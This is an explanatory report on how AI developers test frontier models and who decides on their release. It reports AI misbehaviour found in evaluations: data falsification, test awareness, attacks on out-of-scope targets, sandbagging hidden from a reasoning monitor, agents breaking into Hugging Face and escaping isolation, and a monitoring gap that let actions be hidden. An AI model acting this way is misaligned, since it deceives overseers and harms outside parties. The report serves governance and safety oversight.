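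The outside evidence was more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, reports large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol on tests with real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the main set, compared with 34 for Sol. But it failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges, and it solved none of the seven in the hardest group. OpenAI adds that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

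These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's own, because a model can fail under one set-up and succeed under another. But the first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes expert assessments of a browser and an operating system. Someone had to judge that these successes, together with the benchmark results, were enough. A stricter reader might have kept the finding at "cannot rule out" in September, though this would have made little difference to the safeguards, since the rule treats a model with that finding as having crossed the threshold.

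### From ruling out to written arguments

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research. But it said that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic's older method left room for error between the test and the capability threshold. According to a reply from Anthropic's side to the online post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, staff called the threshold the "red line" and used "yellow line" for the test score beyond which they could no longer rule out that a model had reached it. For AI research, an earlier policy let Anthropic rule this out by showing that the model had not reached an easier checkpoint.

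A checkpoint that tests models on easier work than the capability of concern works well as long as models fail it. In 2024, Anthropic was testing autonomy against tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but it suggests that by February 2026 a checkpoint at two to eight hours could no longer rule out much. Once a model passes the checkpoint, a developer needs either a harder test or a different kind of argument.

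Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, although it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in its rewritten policy. A Risk Report is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer can argue that the risk is acceptable even if the model has a given ability, for instance because of safeguards, and no longer has to show that the model lacks it.

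A written argument can include more kinds of evidence than a test score, and critics can examine its assumptions one by one. But it is also easier to skew toward a desired conclusion, because a company that wants to release a model can nearly always find reasons that look adequate to its own staff, while a score below a fixed threshold is a definite result. A company that writes a Risk Report still needs good capability tests, since safeguards that are sufficient for one level of ability may fail at the next.

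### Speed and quality

Automated tests are quick but give only a partial picture, and studies with experts or novices take much longer. Time pressure can affect even the automated tests, as Anthropic found when it reviewed its late 2024 evaluations. Some of those tests left out basic techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through a problem in writing before answering. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated the models, and it began to track such omissions.

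The longer interval Anthropic then adopted probably helps with difficult elicitation, but the omitted techniques were simple, and a checklist might have helped staff notice the omissions within the original three months. According to the same review, Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy with better ones, although its policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. If a policy names particular tests, staff may have to choose between following it exactly and using the best test they have.

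The invented example above gives some idea of how hurried elicitation can weaken a test. Suppose again that half of 1,000 models have the dangerous ability, but the testers now bring it out in only 70% of those models instead of 95%. The test then clears 500 models, 150 of them dangerous. The share of dangerous models among those cleared rises from about 7% to 30%, even though the models are the same.

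A developer might save time by starting its slow tests on a snapshot, a version of the model saved earlier in training, and then using automated measurements to check that the final version has not changed too much. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are exploring this, but the methods are not yet reliable. Until they are, the developer has to allow for any capabilities the model may have gained since the snapshot.

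### Tests that reach their ceiling

A test reaches its ceiling, or becomes saturated, when strong models answer nearly everything correctly. This can now happen on first use. SRE-Bench measures whether a model can work out how a program operates without seeing its source code. OpenAI first included it in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, and Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's single-attempt score of 88.0% leaves a little more room for improvement, but a successor can gain less than one percentage point on the four-attempt measure.

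A saturated test can still identify a weak model, but it can't show how far one strong model exceeds another. This is a serious problem for rules that compare an updated model with a reference model, such as the "similarly safe" exemption in the European Code. If both models score 99%, the developer could conclude that they are about equal, even if the newer one is far more capable on harder problems.

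Developers who write harder tests also need to set new thresholds. OpenAI retired two cyber tests that it had used for the High level and is considering retiring two of the four biology tests. For the Critical level in biology, it kept one test and introduced three based on unpublished laboratory data. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical in biology. The company acknowledged that the thresholds for the three new tests were difficult to set. It based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and expects to change them as it learns more.

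Old tests can also have faults that show up only when a capable model takes them. In one of the biology tests that OpenAI retired, the model had to pick out working proteins without being told how many there were. Some interim versions of the model inferred that there was only one from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true".

### Models that recognise tests

Test awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters most in tests of behaviour, because a model that behaves well when it thinks it is being tested may behave differently in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100.

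Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, although they look like a large improvement. Apollo had little time, and the model often showed awareness of being tested. At a high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

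OpenAI tried to make its own test harder to recognise by replaying more than 54,000 coding tasks that its employees had given to models. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had shown awareness, the reduction was about 57%, so Astra's expressed awareness doesn't explain its better behaviour. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning than its predecessor.

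Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the scope of its task. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. The institute could not tell how much this had influenced the attacks, so it could not tell how likely Astra would be to do the same to real targets.

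Tests of ability are also vulnerable to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its best. OpenAI instructed its models to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. It also told them to hide this from a monitor that read their reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

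Astra was instructed to do this, so the experiment shows an ability rather than an inclination. It still weakens the case for trusting low scores. A low score can rule out a dangerous ability only if the model was trying, and developers find this harder to verify as models gain more control over their written reasoning. A verified success doesn't have this weakness, because a model can't complete a task without the ability to do it.

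### After days rather than weeks

A few days can be enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. If Astra completes a task and experts confirm the result, further testing won't undo that finding, although it may change the developer's view of how often the model succeeds. A few days can also be enough for a developer to say that it cannot rule out a capability, as OpenAI did on August 7.

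A developer can rule out a capability within a few days mainly when the model is far below the threshold. The developer would need tests that are not saturated, the tools that users will have, and either a version of the model with refusals removed or scores adjusted for refusals. The gap to the threshold should also be larger than any plausible gain from better elicitation. For a model near the threshold, a few days of low scores show only that the testers did not find the capability with the tools and effort they used. Low rates of misbehaviour over three days support an even weaker conclusion if the model recognised half the tests as tests.

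A developer that has to decide before the slower studies finish can apply the stricter safeguards first and relax them if the studies show they aren't needed. In that case, customers will have had a more restricted product than necessary for some weeks. The developer should record which version it tested, how long the tests ran and what it left out, so that staff can compare the quick result with the later ones.

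## Who may decide, and who may object or refuse

After a model is tested, someone has to decide whether to accept the residual risk of releasing it, and the people who ran the tests often lack the authority to do so. That authority is a decision right, the recognised power to approve, refuse, delay or reverse a step in a model's development or use.

Companies often write that a board or committee "oversees" safety. The word could describe a committee that reads a summary four times a year, or one that can stop a launch. It is more useful to ask which of six powers somebody has:

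- Someone who can advise gives an opinion, which the decider may ignore.
- Someone who can approve gives a consent that a step needs before it can go ahead.
- Someone with a veto can stop a step that would otherwise go ahead.
- Someone with a right to be informed learns of a decision and the reasons for it, often after others have made it.
- Someone who can review afterwards examines a past decision and reports on whether it was sound, or at least followed the rules.
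- Someone who can reverse a decision replaces it with another, for example by ordering the company to withdraw a model that is already on sale.

The power to approve differs from a veto when the person holding it doesn't act. If an officer can't be reached, a launch that needs the officer's approval waits, while one the officer can only veto goes ahead. A power to reverse is weaker still, because users may do harm with a model before anyone withdraws it. All of these powers depend on information, since a board can't reverse a decision it hasn't heard about. Whoever appoints the decider also has considerable influence, even if they hold none of the six powers.

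### Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives the main decision to two people, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. In-house experts draft each Risk Report, colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the officer, who decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans to develop or deploy models.

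The officer can also act alone in some matters, including approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions, reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy, and deciding how to interpret the policy when its meaning is unclear. Many launches fall between two Risk Reports, and for those the officer's approval is the clearest decision right in the policy.

Anthropic has no written rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. The natural reading of its policy is that both must agree, so either can block a launch by refusing. But Anthropic has not written that one refusal is enough, named anyone to break a tie, or required the two to take a dispute to the board. The officer, who has the power to interpret the policy, could rule that it requires the officer's consent, but a chief executive who disputed the officer's authority would probably dispute that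 ruling too.

The officer is a member of staff, and the policy contains no fixed term of office and no special protection against removal for refusing a launch. An officer who works well with the chief executive may never need such protection, but might need it badly if they have to refuse a valuable launch. It is easier to write rules for handling a disagreement before one arises.

### When Anthropic's board and trust must approve

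Anthropic's board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees choose some of the directors, normally have a right to be informed. After approving a Risk Report, the chief executive and the officer promptly send both bodies the report, their decision and the internal criticism. Sending the criticism is good practice, because directors who see only the final report may not learn that their own experts objected to it.

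The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a company's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger.

The argument can be true and still lead to a bad result. Suppose five companies sell models that could each help with the same kind of attack. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing its model would leave four others on the market, so none withdraws. A chief executive under commercial pressure will find this reasoning attractive, so it makes sense to require approval from people further from the product. Anthropic must also explain in the report how its abilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

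The rule has two problems. First, someone has to judge whether the argument played a "major" role, and the chief executive and the officer, who present the case, could base it mainly on the strength of Anthropic's safeguards and mention competitors only in passing. The board and the trust might notice, because they would still receive the internal criticism. Second, the approval applies to a Risk Report, and a model launched between two reports may not have one.

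OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also allows for marginal risk. If another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. These conditions are stricter in substance than Anthropic's, but OpenAI does not require a separate board vote.

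The chief executive and the officer propose changes to Anthropic's safety policy itself. These changes need the approval of the board, which consults the trust first. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The policy does not expressly allow either body to reverse a release. A board can ordinarily instruct or replace a chief executive, but that is a drastic way to settle a dispute about one model update.

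### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones. If it isn't clear whether the framework applies to a model, the group decides. It can therefore bring a doubtful update into review, but it can't block it at that stage.

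The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership accepts any residual risk and decides whether to release a model. The group can object, but its role is advisory. Leadership may decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI adds that the group has no ability to "filibuster".

Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. A member who expects to oppose several launches has some reason to worry about reappointment, though this doesn't show that OpenAI has ever removed anyone for objecting. A longer term, or appointment by the board, would remove the worry. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the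 risk, which may discourage it from recommending a delay when a smaller remedy looks almost good enough.

Still, the arrangement has an advantage over Anthropic's. Everyone at OpenAI can tell in advance how a disagreement between the group and the chief executive will end, and the chief executive can't later blame the group for a bad decision. The company also records the group's decisions and reasoning, so if the chief executive overrules the group, its reasons are on record. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information.

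### The committee above OpenAI's chief executive

Under Appendix B of the framework, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and require reports from leadership. The board itself may reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI wrote this in April 2025, before it changed its corporate structure, and the committee now appears to have more power than the appendix describes.

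In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by a nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, reviews each concession. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now belongs to the foundation's board and can require the company to reduce risks, including by halting a release. In safety and security decisions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

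Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in a court case in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had met no resistance. He said that on many other occasions it had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. A right to information can thus work like a veto if the company can't finish the review without answering the committee's questions.

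Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that someone other than the chief executive can delay a model at OpenAI. Outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, so outsiders also don't know how the company interprets "safety and security" or, as a result, which decisions the committee may block.

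Not For Private Gain raises further doubts about the committee's independence. Its members are part-time directors. In September 2026, there was no public sign that they had their own staff, and everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreements required at least one more director to serve only on the foundation's board by late October. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". That description is hard to square with a nonprofit committee that can halt a release.

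The committee also needs to be kept informed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for their hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Earlier incidents had shown that agents could get around their isolation. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about those incidents or took any part in the decisions to continue testing.

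OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also makes the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the European Union, responsible for overseeing systemic risk there. The framework doesn't specify whether they can stop a European launch against the parent company's wishes.

### OpenAI's promised rewrite

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The company said the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

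OpenAI's rewrite of the framework was late by the company's own standard. The 2025 version contains few details about safeguards for models at the "Critical" level, because OpenAI had no such models and expected to update the framework before it had any. On September 1, OpenAI placed Astra at that level under the existing framework. The company introduced stronger controls, but it had to work them out when it already had the model. Not For Private Gain reasonably objects that the framework should already have included them.

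No rewritten version seems to have appeared by late November 2026, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes some newer practices. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to external deployment. It also uses safety cases. The resulting decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and the Safety and Security Committee may oversee them.

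Under Appendix B, the group reviews every deployment the framework covers, so "may" looks like a weaker commitment. It could be loose wording in a post for general readers or reflect what the new framework will contain. Until OpenAI publishes that framework, Appendix B remains the best public account of who decides, and the company's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 still refers readers to it.

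The table shows how the two companies distribute the six powers.

| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | In-house experts, staff who comment on Risk Reports, and usually outside experts | Safety Advisory Group |
| Approve | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the trust if marginal risk is important to the case | Chief executive or a designated person; the Safety and Security Committee also has an approval right, whose terms are not public |
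| Veto | Probably the chief executive or the officer, by withholding consent, but with no express rule | Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release |
| Be informed | Board, trust and, for full Risk Reports, at least 200 employees | Safety and Security Committee; employees may request a summary |
| Review afterwards | Outside reviewers in some cases, and a yearly check of procedure | Safety and Security Committee |
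| Reverse | No express rule in the safety policy | Board |

### A test result on Friday evening

An invented case shows how these powers work under pressure. On Thursday, a company's leadership approves a plan to replace its deployed model with an updated version at nine on Monday morning. At six on Friday evening, a test of the new version returns "cannot rule out" for a capability threshold that the current model clearly hasn't reached, which leaves the company 63 hours to decide what to do.

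Staff should first check whether the planned safeguards are already strong enough for the higher level. If they are, the company may have good grounds to launch on time. OpenAI's framework applies to an update that might plausibly reach a threshold if no existing safeguards report addresses the risks at that threshold.

At OpenAI, staff would take the result to the Safety Advisory Group. The framework has a fast track for urgent reviews, and the group's chair should coordinate with leadership on any immediate response. The group could meet on Saturday and recommend a delay. The launch stops if the chief executive agrees, but can go ahead if the chief executive disagrees, even if the group hasn't finished its review.

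OpenAI has a rule against deploying a model whose residual risk is too high. But the chief executive decides whether to accept that risk, so the rule does little to restrain a chief executive who believes the risk is acceptable.

Only the Safety and Security Committee or the board could then overrule the chief executive. The committee can halt the release if someone reaches its members before Monday. Appendix B does not require anyone to notify them when the chief executive rejects the group's advice, and part-time directors may not be checking messages over the weekend. Requiring that every rejected recommendation go to the committee immediately would take OpenAI very little effort.

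At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer could withdraw approval on Friday night, and the chief executive could also stop the launch. If the officer wants to wait and the chief executive wants to proceed, the outcome is unclear. The policy most naturally means that the launch waits, because it lacks one of the two required approvals. But the officer gave that approval on Thursday, and Anthropic has no express rule allowing an officer to withdraw it.

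The officer could appeal to the board, although the policy has no procedure for this. The trust could request an outside review, but Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, so the review would come far too late. If the chief executive argues that a competitor already sells an equally capable model, the officer could reply that using this argument requires approval from the board and the trust. The chief executive might answer that this rule applies to Risk Reports and nobody is preparing one for Monday's update. That reading would fit the wording of the rule better, although the officer would have the better argument about its purpose.

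In Europe, a material change would also have to wait for a full assessment under the Code of Practice, regardless of how the company resolved its internal disagreement.

Thursday's approval is a problem at both companies because neither has a clear rule that new evidence of this kind cancels it. A developer could fix this by making every approval conditional on the results of any tests still running. A "cannot rule out" result would then suspend the launch automatically, without anyone having to reach a director on a Saturday, and those who wanted to go ahead would need a new approval.

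Waiting would usually be better here, since delaying a harmless update by a week does far less damage than releasing a dangerous one. The case for waiting is weaker if the update also repairs a serious flaw in the model already in service.

### Checks on the deciders inside the company

A company can also review its decision-makers' conduct afterwards. Many large companies have an internal audit team, which checks whether managers follow company rules and reports to the board rather than to those managers. An internal auditor at an AI developer could pick ten recent launches and compare the tests staff ran with the tests the policy required. The auditor could also check whether the safeguards described in a report were switched on and whether the advisory group saw the unfavourable results. The auditor would have no say over launches, which would make it easier to judge them impartially.

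Anthropic has committed to regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy. It has not said who conducts them or whether the results go directly to the board, so it is unclear whether they amount to internal audit in this sense. It also commissions an outside organisation about once a year to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments.

The yearly check covers only procedure. Anthropic would pass even if the chief executive and the officer read every comment, informed the board on time and then approved a dangerous model. But the check can find a missing notification or a report that never reached the trust, and people are less likely to leave such gaps if they know someone will look for them. It works best on specific rules, such as the deadline for a Risk Report.

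Anthropic also gives at least 200 employees the complete Risk Report that the decision-makers saw, and gives all staff with regular clearance a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, Anthropic had committed in its policy to giving all of those staff the complete report. It narrowed the group because some of the information was very sensitive and the company was growing. With 200 readers, it would still be hard for Anthropic to publish a version that hides something important without anyone noticing. Staff also have a channel for reporting suspected breaches of the policy.

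OpenAI assesses its Frontier Governance Framework at least once every 12 months. Its legal department considers what the assessment should take into account, such as changes in the law or in model capabilities. If OpenAI finds that it has failed to follow the EU's Code of Practice, it must write and carry out a plan to correct the failure. This process is useful, but a company's lawyers normally work for its management, and the framework doesn't make them independent for this purpose.

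### Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Outside reviewers don't depend on the chief executive for promotion, though they may depend on the company for access or income. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports are meant to limit this dependence. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation must also have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose reputation and income don't depend entirely on continued work with AI companies. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

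Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that Anthropic needs to protect its legal rights. They assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether the published version leaves out too much. They may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review.

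These are good terms, but Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the trust requests one, or if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and has significant redactions in its public version. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The redactions count as significant if any one of the chief executive, the officer, the board or the trust finds them so.

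The review also comes late. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the officer have usually approved the report by then, so the reviewers' criticism can't prevent that decision, though it can embarrass the company and influence the next one. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may later require this.

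*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, welcomes Risk Reports for making Anthropic more transparent but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside reviewers who work from a finished report partly share this problem, because they can find a bad argument in the report but may not learn about a test result it omits.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

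Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company for a time, with access to some of its systems and staff. They can look for evidence that the company didn't think to include in a report.

METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, tried this at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but they had not verified the repairs.

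OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The publication terms let OpenAI remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently reveal what it had removed. In three weeks, two researchers had found problems that OpenAI's own staff had missed, and the public had to trust OpenAI to decide which of those problems to disclose.

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In that accord, OpenAI had agreed to independent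 assessments of its safety controls.

The four organisations have different tasks. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses to judge a model's behaviour after training. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

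Apollo has better publication terms than METR and Redwood had in the summer. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

Information from conversations with staff is more restricted. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits the findings, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

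Critics think the programme falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

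Some restrictions are reasonable, because internal messages contain trade secrets and personal matters, and evaluators may later work with a competitor. But the restriction on conversations affects the people most likely to know about a problem that management hasn't seen or doesn't want to discuss. An employee may decide not to contact an evaluator if the company will know about it.

thezvi reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration, also found the terms unacceptable. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access despite Altman's public promise. Former employees in this position may have grievances of their own. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, though, they could make the remaining staff more cautious about talking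 to evaluators.

The choice of tasks is a larger limitation for governance. None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out. They may discover that a model misbehaves, but they are not assigned to find out whether the Safety Advisory Group opposed its release or whether leadership ignored the objection. Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, comes closest because it is to include information on how test results influence release decisions.

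Embedded evaluators can advise OpenAI and review some of its work afterwards, but they cannot approve or stop a launch. If they had that power, they would later be assessing their own decisions. It would be better to let them take a serious finding directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

State officials have powers that no invited evaluator has. They can sue a company, and the company can't narrow the scope of the lawsuit by negotiating over access. California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement. ITPro quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, describing the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court has yet to test these claims, and a lawsuit is a slow remedy.

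### Fast authority and divided authority

Concentrating authority in one person makes decisions fast and responsibility clear. In August, for example, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra the day after it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. A company that needed agreement from several boards might have taken a week. But concentrated authority would also let a chief executive launch a model of doubtful safety just as quickly.

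Dividing authority makes it harder for one interest, such as the wish to launch before a competitor, to control a decision. Suppose each of two people would approve a dangerous model 20% of the time. If both must approve and their errors are independent, the model gets through 4% of the time. But if the second person always follows the first, it still gets through 20% of the time.

The independence of the people who sign off matters more than their number. OpenAI's independence is weakened because leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and its two boards share members. Anthropic requires two people for its main decision, but one is the chief executive and the other is a member of staff. Anthropic's trust is more independent but mostly receives information. At both companies, the people best placed to disagree with the chief executive either lack a clear power to stop a launch or may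 learn about the problem too late to use that power.

Divided authority also has drawbacks. If each of the two people would wrongly refuse 10% of safe models, and their errors are independent, together they would block 19%. They have to find time to meet, and each may assume that the other has read the report carefully.

These drawbacks are easier to accept if a company makes a launch easier to stop than to approve. Speed matters most when somebody has found a possible danger, so one person should be able to delay a launch briefly without asking anyone. Approval can usually wait a few days, so it can require more people, including at least one whom the chief executive can't dismiss. For example, a company could let either the safety officer or the chair of the advisory group hold a launch for 72 hours. The hold would automatically trigger a notice to the board, and ending it early would require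 two independent approvals.

A cautious officer could block a product indefinitely by renewing the hold. The company could prevent this by letting the hold expire unless a board committee extends it. It would also need an exception for urgent repairs, since delaying a fix for a dangerous flaw leaves the flaw in place. Kolter's testimony gives some reason to think this arrangement would work. His committee delayed models at least twice and reported no resistance, and OpenAI still released new models every few months.

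## Safety teams and the route from a warning to a decision

An officer who can hold a launch for 72 hours has to hear about a problem before using that power. The first person to notice something wrong with a model is usually an engineer, a tester or someone on call for security, several levels below anyone who can stop the model. Escalation means passing the warning to people with the authority to act on it. It depends on where a company puts its safety staff, what they must do with a warning, and how long each step takes.

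### Standing teams, embedded specialists and transferred staff

A standing safety team is a permanent group whose main job is to assess and reduce risk. OpenAI has several, and its governance framework names a Head of Preparedness and a Head of Safety Systems among the people who may propose changes to the framework. A permanent team can spend months building a test, remember what went wrong with the last model, and give other employees a known place to take concerns. The Frontier Model Forum says that separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it makes assessments more objective.

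Executives control a safety team's budget and computing power, and they can dissolve it. In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned, and moved the remaining members into other research groups. One of those leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. In October 2024, OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. It disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

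Each of these reorganisations at OpenAI can leave employees unsure who handles a given kind of warning. It also shows members of the next safety team that the company can dissolve their team. The changes don't prove that OpenAI does less safety work, since people can continue the same work in another group.

A company can instead place safety specialists in its product and research teams. Unlike the outside evaluators OpenAI invited in, these specialists are employees. They may see a strange-looking result on the day it happens, and they know the project well enough to tell whether it is actually unusual. They can also suggest design changes early, when they are still easy to make.

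Embedded specialists are less independent, because they usually report to the manager whose project they might delay. The company can reduce this problem by having a safety executive set their pay and review their work. Their narrow view is harder to correct. If specialists in four teams each see one odd event, they may not realise that the events form a pattern. They need a shared record of such events, and somebody outside the four teams has to read it.

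The third approach is to move staff from other work when safety needs more people. Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers in August 2026. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that on November 30 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that more than 100 additional employees would move to safety projects. They included some of the company's senior technical team leaders. Anthropic had previously moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running trained models).

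Moving engineers from other teams is much faster than hiring, and engineers who built a system often know its weak points. They are well suited to work with a clear result, such as repairing security flaws. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 of these in its internal systems. Transferred engineers are less suited to judging whether a model is safe to release, because they have to learn how safety tests can mislead, may be checking their own earlier work, and may expect to return to the manager whose model they are assessing.

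Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the November transfer. That is encouraging, because a company that moves staff only in response to problems will have too few in place when the first warnings appear. Transferred staff can add capacity, but the company still needs a permanent team that knows how to handle a warning at any hour.

### OpenAI's incident response plan

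OpenAI summarises its AI Safety Incident Response Plan in its governance framework. A warning can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator, the press, or a review of activity on or off OpenAI's platform. During triage, staff decide whether the event qualifies as an AI safety incident. They rate its severity and notify the appropriate internal teams.

Response teams investigate the cause, extent and effects of the incident and, if necessary, stop it from spreading or doing more harm. OpenAI then works on longer-term repairs and may hold a retrospective to record what it has learned. It also considers whether the law requires an outside report or whether other outside contact is advisable. If a report is due, staff gather the information and send it "within the required deadlines".

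The sequence is sensible, but the summary omits the details that matter most in an emergency. It gives no severity levels and no time limit for any internal step. It also doesn't treat the decision to stop a model as a separate step or specify who may make it. The full plan may include all of this, but after the Hugging Face incident OpenAI announced that it would clarify who could pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

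OpenAI also has a separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan. If the company's own model breaks into a company server, the security team has to close the hole, as it would after a break-in by an outsider, but somebody also has to find out why the model did it and whether it will try again. Staff who treat the event only as a security problem may never start that investigation.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

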